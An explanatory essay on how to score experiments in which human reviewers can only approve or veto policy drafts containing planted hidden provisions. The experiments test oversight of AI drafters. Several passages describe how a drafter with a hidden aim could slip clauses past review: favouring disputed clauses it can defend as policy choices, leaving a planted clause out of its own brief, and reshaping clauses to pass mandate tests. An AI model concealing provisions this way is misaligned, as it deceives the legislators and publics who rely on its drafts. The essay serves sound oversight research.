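# How to score whether reviewers catch hidden provisions in policy drafts when people disagree about what is harmful

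## What does a ratification experiment measure, and why is it hard to score?

A ratification experiment tests reviewers who can only approve or veto drafts of laws, regulations or other policy documents. The experimenters insert a planted provision, a clause whose presence or effect most readers will overlook, into some of the drafts. The share of those drafts that the reviewers veto gives some idea of how well human approval would protect against an AI system that hides provisions in the policies it drafts. The experiment is hard to score because it is hard to decide which vetoes were right, as a 2025 vote in the US Congress shows.

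On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted yes. Twelve days later, the Washington Examiner reported, she wrote that she had not known about a section on pages 278 and 279 and would have voted no if she had. The section barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that restrict AI. It was 450 words long, according to Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and it exempted laws that make AI easier to procure, deploy or operate. Given the margin, a no from Greene would have defeated the bill unless somebody else had switched sides.

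The section was publicly known before the vote. A body of securities regulators wrote to Congress against it on 16 May, six days earlier, and the news site CalMatters covered it the same day; Tuquero cites both. Greene had missed it, and Democratic colleagues told her she should have read the bill. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the section. The Markup reported that senators had already cut the ban to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding.

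This case is hard to score as a bad clause that one set of reviewers missed and the next set caught, because the clause had serious defenders. Senator Ted Cruz argued that fifty different sets of state rules would drive AI development out of the country and give China the lead, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, argued much the same. In a poll of 1,022 voters that Tuquero cites, 59% opposed a ten-year moratorium, and the rest favoured it or had no firm view. The Senate tally probably overstates the agreement that the clause was bad. A handful of Republican dissenters and a united Democratic minority were enough to defeat it, and once its defeat was certain, few senators had much reason to keep supporting it.

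### Chatbots as drafters

As far as anyone has reported, people wrote the moratorium, but congressional staff now use chatbots for much of this kind of writing. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), one Republican aide describes writing appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill and left in the time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Any review of the filing missed the stray text. State legislators also draft with chatbots. Odenbach, a South Dakota lawmaker, told News From The States that he had asked Grok for first drafts of bills, though he could not recall which ones.

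Much of this text goes to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory language. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, relays a Politico report in which an unnamed adviser to the office claims that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch. The office was already busy in the Congress that ended in January 2025, when it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. Of its attorneys, 58% now have less than ten years of service. Requests in the first sixty days of the current Congress were 72% higher than two years earlier, according to a Russian-language summary of the Politico report, The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*. That figure covers a short period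 and does not separate AI drafts from the rest.

These lawyers find small errors with large effects. In TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026), Wade Ballou, who headed the office from 2016 to 2024, says a drafter has to know whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, and he expects AI to miss such distinctions. Another of Politico's sources, in The Insider's summary, pointed to definitions. A bill that defines "state" as one of the fifty states excludes the District of Columbia and Indian reservations from the programme without mentioning either. A third kind of error is a citation to the wrong section of the US Code. These mistakes aren't sabotage, but they bear on ratification because they look like ordinary drafting, as a planted provision would.

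Reviewers who read an AI-generated summary instead of the text may do no better. Legis1 reported from a House hearing in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of 3,000 AI-generated bill summaries had met the accuracy standards of the Congressional Research Service, which writes bill summaries for Congress. Some of the failures may have been harmless, since a summary can miss those standards without misleading anyone about the main point.

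Politico's reporters had found no bill written entirely by AI among those that either chamber had voted on. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that he saw no cause for panic, because senior staff and then the members themselves vet initial drafts. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who uses the tools regularly, worried that a lobbyist could put AI-written language in front of a committee chair and that it could pass without any lawyer having read it. She knew of no case where this had happened.

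Current House guidance forbids staff to let AI finalize legislation, so a person must finalize the bill, but the guidance doesn't specify how much work that person must do. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, nobody the Post asked knew of a staffer whom either chamber had formally disciplined for breaking its AI rules. The human share of the work could shrink to approving or rejecting the finished text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over institutions, without any sudden seizure of power, as AI systems take over the work for which those institutions used to need people. If that happens in lawmaking, approving or vetoing finished text may be the main influence people keep, so it matters how much they can achieve with it.

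### The basic experiment

A ratification experiment tries to measure how well reviewers catch hidden provisions in policy drafts. An invented bill about rental deposits is a suitably mundane example.

1. The experimenters write a mandate, the written instruction that fixes what the draft is for. Here it is to make landlords return a tenant's deposit within thirty days and to fine those who are late.
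2. A drafter, human or AI, turns the mandate into several pages of statutory text.
3. In some of the drafts, which they pick at random, the experimenters insert a planted provision or have the drafter insert one. In the deposit bill it could be a line among the definitions under which "deposit" excludes any sum that the lease describes as a fee. A landlord could then rename the deposit and keep it.
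4. Reviewers receive the mandate and a draft. They cannot amend the text or question the drafter. The experimenters also have to choose how much to tell them about the chance that something is hidden in it.
5. A time limit applies, because real reviewers have other bills to read.
6. Each reviewer approves or vetoes, and may also have to give a reason.

Reviewers need a specific mandate to compare the draft against. If the mandate is vague, a planted provision is hard to tell from a choice that the drafter had to make anyway. The mandate serves the same purpose as the answers that Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period, got from committee staff. As TaxProf Blog recounts, he would grill them about their policy choices before he wrote any statute. In the mid-1990s, the House's tax-writing committee began to require actual bill text before its drafting sessions,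 and text could then come before the decisions it was meant to carry out.

Step 4 makes the experiment harsher than ordinary lawmaking, where, as several experts told McQue, there are plenty of chances to edit a draft. This is deliberate, because the experiment isolates the last check. A weak result would not show that the earlier checks are weak. The experiment resembles a vote on final passage, like the one Greene faced. She could only accept the bill with the moratorium in it or reject the whole bill.

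A published experiment of exactly this design, with human reviewers, planted provisions and a bare choice between approval and veto, is hard to find, if one exists. The closest studies each lack part of the design. *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one language model could identify whom another's bill amendment secretly favoured, and left human readers to future work. *AI-Voyager* (2026) reports a study in which human readers, most of them with little familiarity with the bills, used an AI aid to interpret real AI bills. With the aid hidden, they then had seven minutes to answer five questions aloud about the bill's purpose, its provisions, the people it affects and similar matters. This measured understanding, not how often people catch a planted clause. Evidence on how well reviewers would do therefore has to come from related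 tasks, and applying it to policy drafts is an extrapolation.

### From verdicts to scores

Suppose reviewers judge 200 drafts, half of which contain a planted provision. For now, a veto counts as a catch, whatever the reviewer's reason. Every verdict then falls into one of four cells.

| | Reviewer vetoes | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Draft with a planted provision | Hit: 80 | Miss: 20 |
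| Unplanted draft | False alarm: 10 | Correct approval: 90 |

The hit rate is the share of drafts containing a planted provision that reviewers veto, here 80 out of 100 drafts, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of drafts without a planted provision that they veto, here 10%. The base rate is the share of all drafts that contain a planted provision, here 50%. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so the base rate does not affect the calculation, though it may still affect how people behave.

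A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who vetoes every draft has a hit rate of 100%, even without reading any of them. Signal detection theory, which deals with telling signal from noise, uses both rates to calculate two numbers. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well reviewers distinguish drafts with planted provisions from drafts without them. The criterion, c, measures how suspicious reviewers must be before they object.

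d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives the point, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. For the reviewers in the table:

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

c = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22

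The formulas can be pictured as two bell curves showing how much suspicion drafts raise in a reviewer. The first curve is for unplanted drafts. The second, for drafts with a planted provision, has the same shape but is shifted towards more suspicion, and d′ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. The reviewer vetoes drafts above a certain level of suspicion. Ten percent of the unplanted drafts are above this threshold, which puts it 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of the first curve. The point halfway between the middles of the two curves is at 1.06 on the same scale, and c is the threshold's distance beyond that point, 0.22. A positive c means that reviewers lean towards approval, and a negative c means that they lean towards objecting.

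A second group of reviewers might have 95% hits and 40% false alarms. They look much better than the first group on hits alone, but their d′ is lower, at about 1.90, and their c is about −0.70. They catch more hidden provisions because they object to nearly everything that seems odd, and they are slightly worse at telling the two kinds of draft apart. A legislature might still prefer them if a missed provision does far more harm than a needless veto. d′ doesn't account for that difference in harm.

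Calculating d′ has two practical problems. First, if reviewers catch all of 20 planted provisions, z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix is to add one half to the number of vetoes and one to the number of drafts in both rows, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21, or about 98%. Second, the calculation relies on the two curves having the same spread. Some planted provisions will be obvious and others nearly invisible, so the second curve is probably wider, and d′ then changes somewhat with where the reviewers draw their line.

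### What every cell takes for granted

Statisticians have ways around both of these technical problems. With policy text, the trouble starts earlier, when someone has to fill in the table. Whether a suitcase contains a knife doesn't depend on who looks at the X-ray. But scoring a veto of the deposit bill as a hit, or an approval as a miss, assumes that the bill deserved a veto. Tenants would probably agree that the line about fees is a loophole. A landlord might reply that charges for cleaning or lost keys were never deposits and that the line keeps such disputes out of court. The bottom row likewise assumes that a draft with no planted provision deserved approval, but a reviewer may think that thirty days is too short or that the state should leave deposits alone.

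In the table, Greene's vote counts as a miss by her own later judgment but as a correct approval by Cruz's, even though she did not know what she was approving. The facts are the same in both accounts, including the page numbers.

The experimenters know which drafts contain a planted clause because they inserted the clauses themselves, so they can put each draft in the correct row. But this doesn't tell them whether reviewers were right to stop a draft. If a planted clause happens to improve the bill, a veto still counts as a success, which makes the score a less accurate measure of protection against harm, the reason for running the experiment.

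The disagreement doesn't have to be large to change the numbers. If a second scorer of the same 200 verdicts considers 25 of the 100 planted provisions harmless and the drafts that contain them fit to pass, those 25 drafts move into the bottom row. Reviewers had vetoed 15 of them and approved 10. By the second scorer's judgment, then, reviewers vetoed 65 of the 75 drafts that deserved a veto and 25 of the 125 that deserved approval.

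| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Second scorer | 87% | 20% | 1.95 | −0.13 |

Both scorers have the same verdicts from the same reviewers, but the first would report that the reviewers are a little slow to object, and the second that they are a little too quick.

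## Who can say that a planted provision is harmful?

The two scorers of the 200 verdicts disagreed about 25 clauses because they used different reference standards. A reference standard is the rule or judgment that determines the right answer for each draft. A study could take its standard from the experimenters, a panel of experts, a majority of lay raters or the full spread of ratings. All four require somebody to decide whether a clause does harm. Other standards avoid that decision, for instance by comparing the draft with the mandate, but a legislature that wants protection from harmful clauses will eventually ask which clauses were harmful.

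### Experimenters, experts and majorities

The experimenters' own judgment is the easiest standard to use, and it's better than it sounds. They know what the line about fees in the deposit bill does, because they wrote it to do that. They can also write down the harm before any reviewer sees a draft, which stops them from changing the answer key to fit the results.

But people who have just invented a loophole can easily miss that it might be harmless. For example, another statute may already limit what a landlord can call a fee, so the renamed deposit would still be protected. The experimenters may also share a political outlook and plant mostly provisions that people with that outlook would dislike. If an AI drafter chose the clause, the experimenters lose their main advantage and have to work out its effect like everyone else.

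A panel of housing lawyers would probably know about the other statute, but predicting what a clause will do doesn't settle whether it should be law. Ted Cruz knew what the AI moratorium would do and wanted it. A tenants' lawyer and a landlords' lawyer could agree on every consequence of the line about fees and still disagree about whether it is harmful, so the choice of panel partly determines the result.

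Lawyers also disagree about what a text means. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court split five to four on whether a fish was a "tangible object" under a law against destroying evidence. The split shows that lawyers can still disagree after full briefing and months of thought, which is more than a panel in an experiment will get. Because the Court mostly takes hard cases, though, we can't infer from it how often lawyers disagree about ordinary drafting.

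The case for letting a majority of lay raters set the standard is different. The law will bind these people, and a majority can be more reliable than its individual members. If eleven raters each judge a clause correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

That arithmetic works against the study when the clause is planted. Most readers will miss its effect, so raters will tend to make the same mistake. If each rater has only a 30% chance of recognizing what the line about fees does, a majority of eleven will be right about 8% of the time. Telling raters what the clause does before they rate it removes much of this problem, but somebody then has to write a neutral explanation.

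A majority can also overlook harm to a small group. The definition of "state" that leaves out the District of Columbia does not harm most raters, and they may well call it harmless. The District's residents would be outvoted on any panel that mirrors the national population.

### Careless raters and raters who disagree

Suppose six of ten raters call the line about fees harmful. The other four may have skimmed it, or they may have understood it and decided that landlords should be free to charge fees. The votes look the same in both cases. Researchers should correct for skimming, but if they also correct for the considered view, they are taking a side in a political dispute and reporting the result as a measurement.

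Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, faced this problem in political text. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or the conclusion unstated. In one of their examples, someone declines a COVID vaccine because she wants to have children some day, and the reader has to supply the claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Many planted provisions similarly leave the reader to infer their effect. Five annotators with written guidelines judged whether each of 1,482 tweets about vaccination or immigration contained an enthymeme, and they disagreed on 37% of them. Tweets are very different from statutes, so that figure shouldn't be applied to a panel of lawyers.

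The annotators also differed in how often they dissented. When the other four agreed, one annotator voted against them 1.4% of the time and another 16.5%. The frequent dissenter may have applied their own standard consistently, but a person can also be consistently wrong. As Pastor and Oostdijk point out, the votes alone are not enough to distinguish valid differences in reading from lapses.

Recent statistical methods try to separate real disagreement from carelessness by collecting more than votes. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) groups raters in advance by background and allows each group its own right answer to each item. It also estimates the probability that each rater gives their group's answer instead of a careless one. For example, the model attributes one tenant's repeated disagreement with other tenants to carelessness, but records two answers when tenants as a group disagree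 with landlords.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated ratings, where they knew the truth. They created 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and gave each of 500 items five ratings. As the groups disagreed on more items, conventional methods got worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that allows only one right answer per item. The simulation favored NUTMEG because the simulated raters behaved much as the model assumes.

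The team tested NUTMEG on real ratings by training language models to predict how demographic groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts. NUTMEG's labels improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, perhaps because views of offensiveness didn't divide along demographic lines in that dataset.

A policy study would face the same difficulty. The researchers would have to guess which groups matter for each bill, and people within a group don't all agree. The model would classify a landlord who finds the line about fees shabby as careless, because most landlords in the sample defend it. Small groups also require more ratings per item. In the simulations, the model needed five ratings per item to recover a group's answers with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of the raters, and more than fifteen when it made up 10%.

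The method in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require groups, but it requires more from each rater. The paper distinguishes four reasons why a label may differ from the expected one. For the deposit bill, a clause may be hard for everybody, a rater may be strict or sloppy with every clause, a rater may be tired that day, or a rater may have a different and stable view of the right answer. If the same person rates the same clause again, an answer caused by tiredness should change, while one based on a considered view shouldn't change much.

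To estimate these components, Chew and colleagues used an existing dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and they explained their answers in writing. Two months later the same four judged the pooled answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written which. If an annotator rejected their own earlier answer, that answer counted as an error.

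The results depended on which judgments the team treated as correct. When the team used the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, partly because the team had identified those items from the pattern of annotations. When it instead compared annotations with each annotator's own later judgment, the differences between items almost vanished, and most of the variation was between annotators. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's answers more often than expected from their general strictness. The team concludes that individual standards describe this task better than a single shared truth.

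With only four annotators and one task, this is suggestive at best. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree regularly because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and that specialists may agree because they know more than the novices. They treat the pattern as evidence, but not proof, of legitimate differences in interpretation.

The same design would be a lot of work for policy drafts. With 20 clauses and ten panelists, the first round produces 200 answers with explanations. If every panelist then judges every explanation, the second round adds 2,000 judgments. With only 200 explanations, it may be better to have someone read them all. That person could tell without a statistical model that a panelist who writes that the line about fees only covers cleaning has misread it.

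### What a forced answer hides

So far each rater has had to choose between "harmful" and "acceptable". Some raters will think either answer is defensible, and a forced choice hides this.

Raters may disagree partly because the question is unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which leave out context that the rater needs, from vague concepts, which are not properly defined. "Is this clause harmful?" has both problems. It leaves out whether to compare the clause with current law or with the same bill minus the clause, and "harmful" could mean harmful to tenants, to the public or to anyone at all. Experimenters can specify the comparison in one sentence. Defining harm is harder, because a precise definition decides in advance whether some of the clauses are harmful.

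Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when raters must pick one answer even if they consider several reasonable. They looked at language models that rate the output of other AI systems in place of people, for instance by judging whether a comment is toxic. Developers usually decide whether to trust such a judge by comparing its ratings with human ones. They make each person choose a single answer, then combine the answers into one correct label per item. Guerdan and colleagues compared this procedure with one that lets people mark every answer they consider reasonable, across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. The judges that ranked best under forced choice performed at most 31% worse than those selected using the fuller ratings. This figure comes from rating AI output, so we can't use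 it to predict the size of the effect for policy drafts.

The same reversal can easily happen with human reviewers. Suppose ten panelists rate three clauses, and under forced choice six call each clause harmful. If the panelists can also answer "either is defensible", the clauses turn out to be quite different.

| | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "harmful" is defensible | 6 | 0 | 0 |
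| Only "acceptable" is defensible | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is defensible | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Forced to choose, say "harmful" | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Team A vetoes the first clause and approves the other two, while Team B does the opposite. Against the majority label, A gets one clause right and B gets two, so B wins. If we instead score each verdict by how many panelists would consider it defensible, A gets 6, 10 and 10, or 26 out of a possible 30, and B gets 4, 9 and 9, or 22. A wins under this scoring, and it also caught the only clause that anybody on the panel thought indefensible.

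If panelists are allowed to mark both answers as acceptable, those who want to avoid an argument can do so every time. If the whole panel did this, any answer a reviewer gave would be scored as correct. A study could ask panelists for a reason whenever they accept both answers, or also have them choose one and report how often using that choice changes the result.

### One panel, three hit rates

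The choice of standard can matter more than most differences between reviewers. Suppose ten panelists rate 20 planted clauses as harmful or acceptable, and reviewers then judge 20 drafts, each containing one of the clauses.

| Panelists who call the clause harmful | Clauses | Reviewers flag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 to 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 0 to 4 | 6 | 1 |

The same reviews give three accurate hit rates, depending on who decides which clauses are harmful. If at least eight panelists must call a clause harmful, reviewers caught 7 of 8, or 88%. If half the panel is enough, they caught 10 of 14, or 71%. If the experimenters' judgment is the standard, every planted clause counts, and reviewers caught 11 of 20, or 55%.

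The false-alarm rate also changes, as it did for the second scorer. Suppose the reviewers also saw 20 drafts with no planted provision and flagged 2 of them. Flags on clauses below the cut-off count as false alarms if the study treats those clauses as harmless, but are left out of the calculation if the study drops the clauses.

| Standard | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every planted clause is harmful | 55% | 10% | 1.41 |
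| At least 5 of 10 panelists | 71% | 12% | 1.76 |
| At least 8 of 10, the rest harmless | 88% | 19% | 2.04 |
| At least 8 of 10, the rest dropped | 88% | 10% | 2.43 |

The experimenters should fix the cut-off before seeing these numbers, because choosing it afterwards would make it easy to get a preferred result. They should also be cautious about the 88%, since seven out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%, at the 95% confidence level.

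A study can avoid the cut-off by weighting each clause by the share of panelists who call it harmful. If an average of nine panelists call a clause in the top band harmful, six in the middle band and two in the bottom band, for flagged and unflagged clauses alike, then the panel has made 120 judgments of harm in total. Of these, 83 concern clauses that reviewers flagged, so the weighted hit rate is 69%. This means that a randomly chosen judgment of harm has a 69% chance of concerning a clause that reviewers flagged.

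Keeping the distribution of votes can reveal differences that a majority label hides. Pastor and Oostdijk trained one model to predict how the five annotators' votes would split. Scored against the majority label, it did about as well as their ordinary text model (0.675 against 0.671, out of a maximum of 1). But it predicted the exact split for 23.8% of tweets, compared with 14.6% for the ordinary model.

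They also describe an uninformed way to score well on such measures. A model that always predicts a nearly even split will look accurate on disputed items, because the votes on those items are close to even. A study of reviewers could make a similar mistake if it rewarded them for matching the panel. When 60% of a panel calls a clause harmful, it isn't obvious that 60% of reviewers should veto it.

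An average over panelists can also hide that reviewers catch more of what one group considers harmful than of what another does. Suppose five of the ten panelists are tenants and five are landlords, and each group made 60 of the 120 judgments of harm. The reviewers might have flagged the clauses in 52 of the tenants' judgments and only 31 of the landlords'. The hit rate would then be 87% by the tenants' standard and 52% by the landlords', which is consistent with the table and the average of 69%. For a bill about deposits, the two rates seem more useful than their average. A study can report them only if it recorded who the panelists were and recruited enough of each group. NUTMEG has the same requirements.

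### Dropping the disputed clauses

Researchers often handle disagreement by removing the items that cause it. For example, experimenters studying ethics review kept the proposals on which their raters agreed most. In the 20-clause example, this would mean scoring reviewers only on the eight clauses that at least eight panelists call harmful, and reporting a score of 88%.

The score would then be easy to defend, because few people would object to the answer key. But a drafter with a hidden aim has good reasons to avoid those eight clauses. A clause that nearly everybody condemns is hard to justify once somebody notices it. A disputed clause has a respectable defence, such as the landlord's argument that cleaning charges were never deposits, so if a reviewer asks about it, the drafter can pass it off as an ordinary policy choice. Reviewers in this example also flagged only 3 of the 6 clauses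 in the middle band. A drafter that kept to that band would get half its clauses through, and the published 88% would not reflect this.

Agreed clauses arguably give at least a firm basis for comparison. If reviewers miss clauses that nine in ten panelists call harmful, disagreement about values can't excuse them, so a low score on these clauses is quite informative. And if two groups of reviewers judge the same eight clauses, a slanted answer key can't explain the difference between them. These are good reasons to include agreed clauses in every study and to report the score on them separately.

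A high score is less informative, because it doesn't measure how reviewers do outside the agreed set. The ranking of two groups can even reverse when the disputed clauses are counted. Suppose a second group of reviewers flags 6 of the 8 agreed clauses, 5 of the 6 in the middle band and 4 of the 6 at the bottom. It flags one fewer agreed clause than the first group, which flagged 7, but it flags 15 of the 20 planted clauses overall, compared with the first group's 11. Dropping the disputed clauses was supposed to avoid the question of whether those extra flags are useful catches or needless objections.

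It seems better to keep the disputed clauses and publish the panel's votes on each one, so that readers can apply their own cut-off. Even then, the low catch rates in the disputed bands are hard to interpret. Reviewers approved five of the six clauses that most panelists thought acceptable, but they may have overlooked those five or understood them and had no objection.

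## Can concealment be scored without settling what is harmful?

A study can find out whether reviewers missed a clause or saw it and didn't mind, without asking a panel whether the clause is harmful. Landlords and tenants who will never agree about a fee clause in a deposit bill can still agree that a particular reviewer didn't know it was there. The reviewer can also say how she would have voted if she had known.

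Experimenters can score concealment against four reference standards that don't require a verdict on harm. They can check what reviewers noticed against a brief written by whoever planted the hidden clause. They can compare the clause with the mandate. They can ask whether knowing about the clause would have mattered to the decision, or they can tell reviewers about it and see whether they object. All four still require some judgment, but these judgments are narrower than deciding whether the clause is harmful.

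### The planter's brief

Before anyone reviews a draft, the person who plants the clause writes down where it is, what it should do and why a reader is likely to miss it. For the line about fees, that person might write that it lets landlords keep a deposit by renaming it, and that readers tend to skim definitions. A reviewer who can describe that effect has found the clause and wasn't deceived, even if she approves of it.

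Other people can check the brief's claims about the text. If a housing lawyer points out that another statute already stops landlords from renaming deposits, the experimenters can correct the brief or choose another clause before the study starts.

This is the most direct standard for concealment, and any study that plants clauses should probably have a brief for each one. But it counts a trivial clause as much as a serious one. An AI drafter that writes its own brief may also leave something out. If it plants two clauses and describes only one, a reviewer who objects to the other will seem to have raised a false alarm. Someone other than the drafter should therefore compare the draft line by line with a version that contains no planted clause.

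### Departure from the mandate

Under the mandate standard, a clause counts against the draft if it undoes something the mandate asked for or adds something it didn't ask for. The line about fees clearly fails because the mandate was to make landlords return deposits, and the line lets them keep the money.

Choices that the mandate leaves open are harder to judge. The drafter has to set the fine for late landlords, and a five-dollar fine would comply with the mandate but make it worthless. The drafter also has to pick a starting date, which the mandate doesn't mention, but nobody will object to that addition. Experimenters need a rule for deciding which additions count, and legislatures have tried several such rules.

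Most US state constitutions limit a bill to a single subject. These rules are meant to stop legislators from attaching an unpopular measure to a popular bill, and to protect readers from surprises. They would catch a tax break for racetracks in the deposit bill, but not the line about fees, which is about rental deposits on any reading. A competent drafter would rarely plant anything far enough off the subject to break the rule. Courts also have to decide how broad a subject can be, and "housing" covers a great deal.

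The US Senate's Byrd rule is closer to a mandate standard. It applies to reconciliation bills, which carry out Congress's budget instructions to its committees and can't be blocked by a minority refusing to end debate. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), the rule bars matter that is "extraneous" to those instructions and defines six kinds. One kind has no effect on spending or revenue. Another has budgetary effects that are "merely incidental" to the rest of the provision. Senator Robert Byrd proposed the rule in 1985, when he complained of 122 extraneous items in one bill.

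A senator has to raise the objection, and the presiding officer rules on it with advice from the Senate's Parliamentarian. If the objection succeeds, the Senate strikes the offending text and keeps the rest of the bill, unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. Reviewers in a ratification experiment can't strike part of a draft and keep the rest.

Experimenters could still borrow one of the Parliamentarian's tests. Text that sets the terms of a spending programme can generally stay if removing it would change the estimated spending. Similarly, experimenters could remove a planted provision and check whether the draft still fulfils its mandate. The deposit bill no longer fulfils its mandate without the fine, but it does so better without the line about fees. People with opposite views about landlords should be able to agree on both results.

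The Byrd rule also shows where such tests go wrong. Senators have used it to remove tables of contents and short titles, so extraneous text isn't always sinister. The "merely incidental" test requires somebody to weigh a provision's budgetary effects against its other effects, and the R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test* calls this the most controversial part of the rule.

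Drafters can also adapt to the test. Greene voted on a reconciliation bill in the House, where the Byrd rule doesn't apply. In the Senate, where it does, the AI moratorium reappeared as a condition on federal funding, which gave it a link to the budget that a simple ban didn't have. An AI drafter could similarly write a clause that mainly serves some other purpose but also serves the mandate a little.

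The mandate standard also provides no way to criticize the mandate itself. If the mandate had told the drafter to exempt fees, the same line would count as faithful drafting. That is reasonable in a test of whether drafters follow instructions, but it doesn't protect tenants from a mandate that exempts fees.

### Would it have mattered?

Shareholders voting on a merger are in much the same position as the reviewers. They receive a long document from people who want their approval, and they can't amend the deal. US securities law therefore forbids companies to omit a "material" fact from the document, and the courts have had to decide which facts are material.

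The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC and had put five nominees on its ten-member board, arranged to take over the rest of the company. TSC's shareholders approved the deal, but one of them, Northway, sued because the document they had received left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. An appeals court sided with Northway on the omissions, counting a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

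The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important when deciding how to vote. Nobody has to show that the fact would have changed the vote. The Court also held that the disclosure rule is meant to let shareholders make an informed choice, as well as to secure a fair deal. A company can therefore break the rule even if the merger was good for its shareholders.

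The test is useful for policy drafts because it separates an informed choice from a good outcome. A tenant and a landlord would probably both want to know about the line on fees before voting, even though the tenant would vote against it and the landlord for it. Cruz and Greene disagreed about whether the AI moratorium should pass, but both clearly thought it was important. A panel that disagrees about whether a clause is harmful may therefore still agree that it is material, though nobody seems to have tested this on policy drafts.

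Materiality still requires judgment. The Court noted that the facts are often undisputed, but that deciding what a reasonable shareholder would infer from them requires "delicate assessments." In the TSC case, part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy stock later at a fixed price. An investment bank had valued them at about $3.50 each, but the document sent to shareholders listed their market price, $5.25. By the appeals court's calculation, the lower value cut the apparent gain for holders of common stock from 22% to 2%. The companies used earlier share prices and got 14%. The Supreme Court declined to rule that the omission was obviously material and left the question for trial.

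Later decisions kept the test flexible. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug maker argued that reports of side effects were immaterial unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The Court rejected that threshold, as the law firm Proskauer recounts, and asked instead whether the information would have significantly altered the "total mix" available to investors. Experimenters should similarly hesitate to call a clause material just because it moves more than a fixed sum of money. The total mix also includes the rest of the draft. If the bill's summary states plainly that fees don't count as deposits, it discloses this even to a reviewer who skips the definitions.

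The test is harder to transfer to policy drafts because their reviewers have no single common interest. Investors all care what their shares are worth, so a court can imagine a reasonable investor. But a clause about hunting licences may be decisive for one reviewer and irrelevant to another. Experimenters can tell real reviewers about the clause instead of imagining a reasonable one.

### Scoring a vote by the voter's own values

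An informed objection is one that a reviewer makes after being plainly told about the provision and its effect. Scoring reviewers against it has a precedent in research on elections. In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) proposed that citizens do their democratic duty if, most of the time, they vote as they would have with full information. A correct vote in this sense fits the voter's own values, whether or not it is for the better candidate.

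*An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, by Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, describes the original experiment. Participants followed a mock primary campaign with incomplete information about the candidates, then voted. The researchers next gave them everything there was to know about two of the candidates and asked whether they would keep their vote or switch. About two-thirds kept it, and the researchers counted them as having voted correctly. A coin toss between two candidates would be correct half the time, so two-thirds isn't as high as it sounds.

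The procedure is too slow and expensive for a real electorate, so Lau and Redlawsk devised a substitute that uses survey data. It combines each voter's preferences and priorities with experts' judgments of where the candidates stand to work out which candidate fits the voter best. By this measure, about 75% of voters chose correctly in the five US presidential elections from 1972 to 1988. A later analysis of nine elections found a little over three-quarters, according to National Review's *An Upside of Polarization?*. When Lau and Redlawsk applied both measures to the votes in their experiments, the two agreed a little over 74% of the time, so the survey figures are rough.

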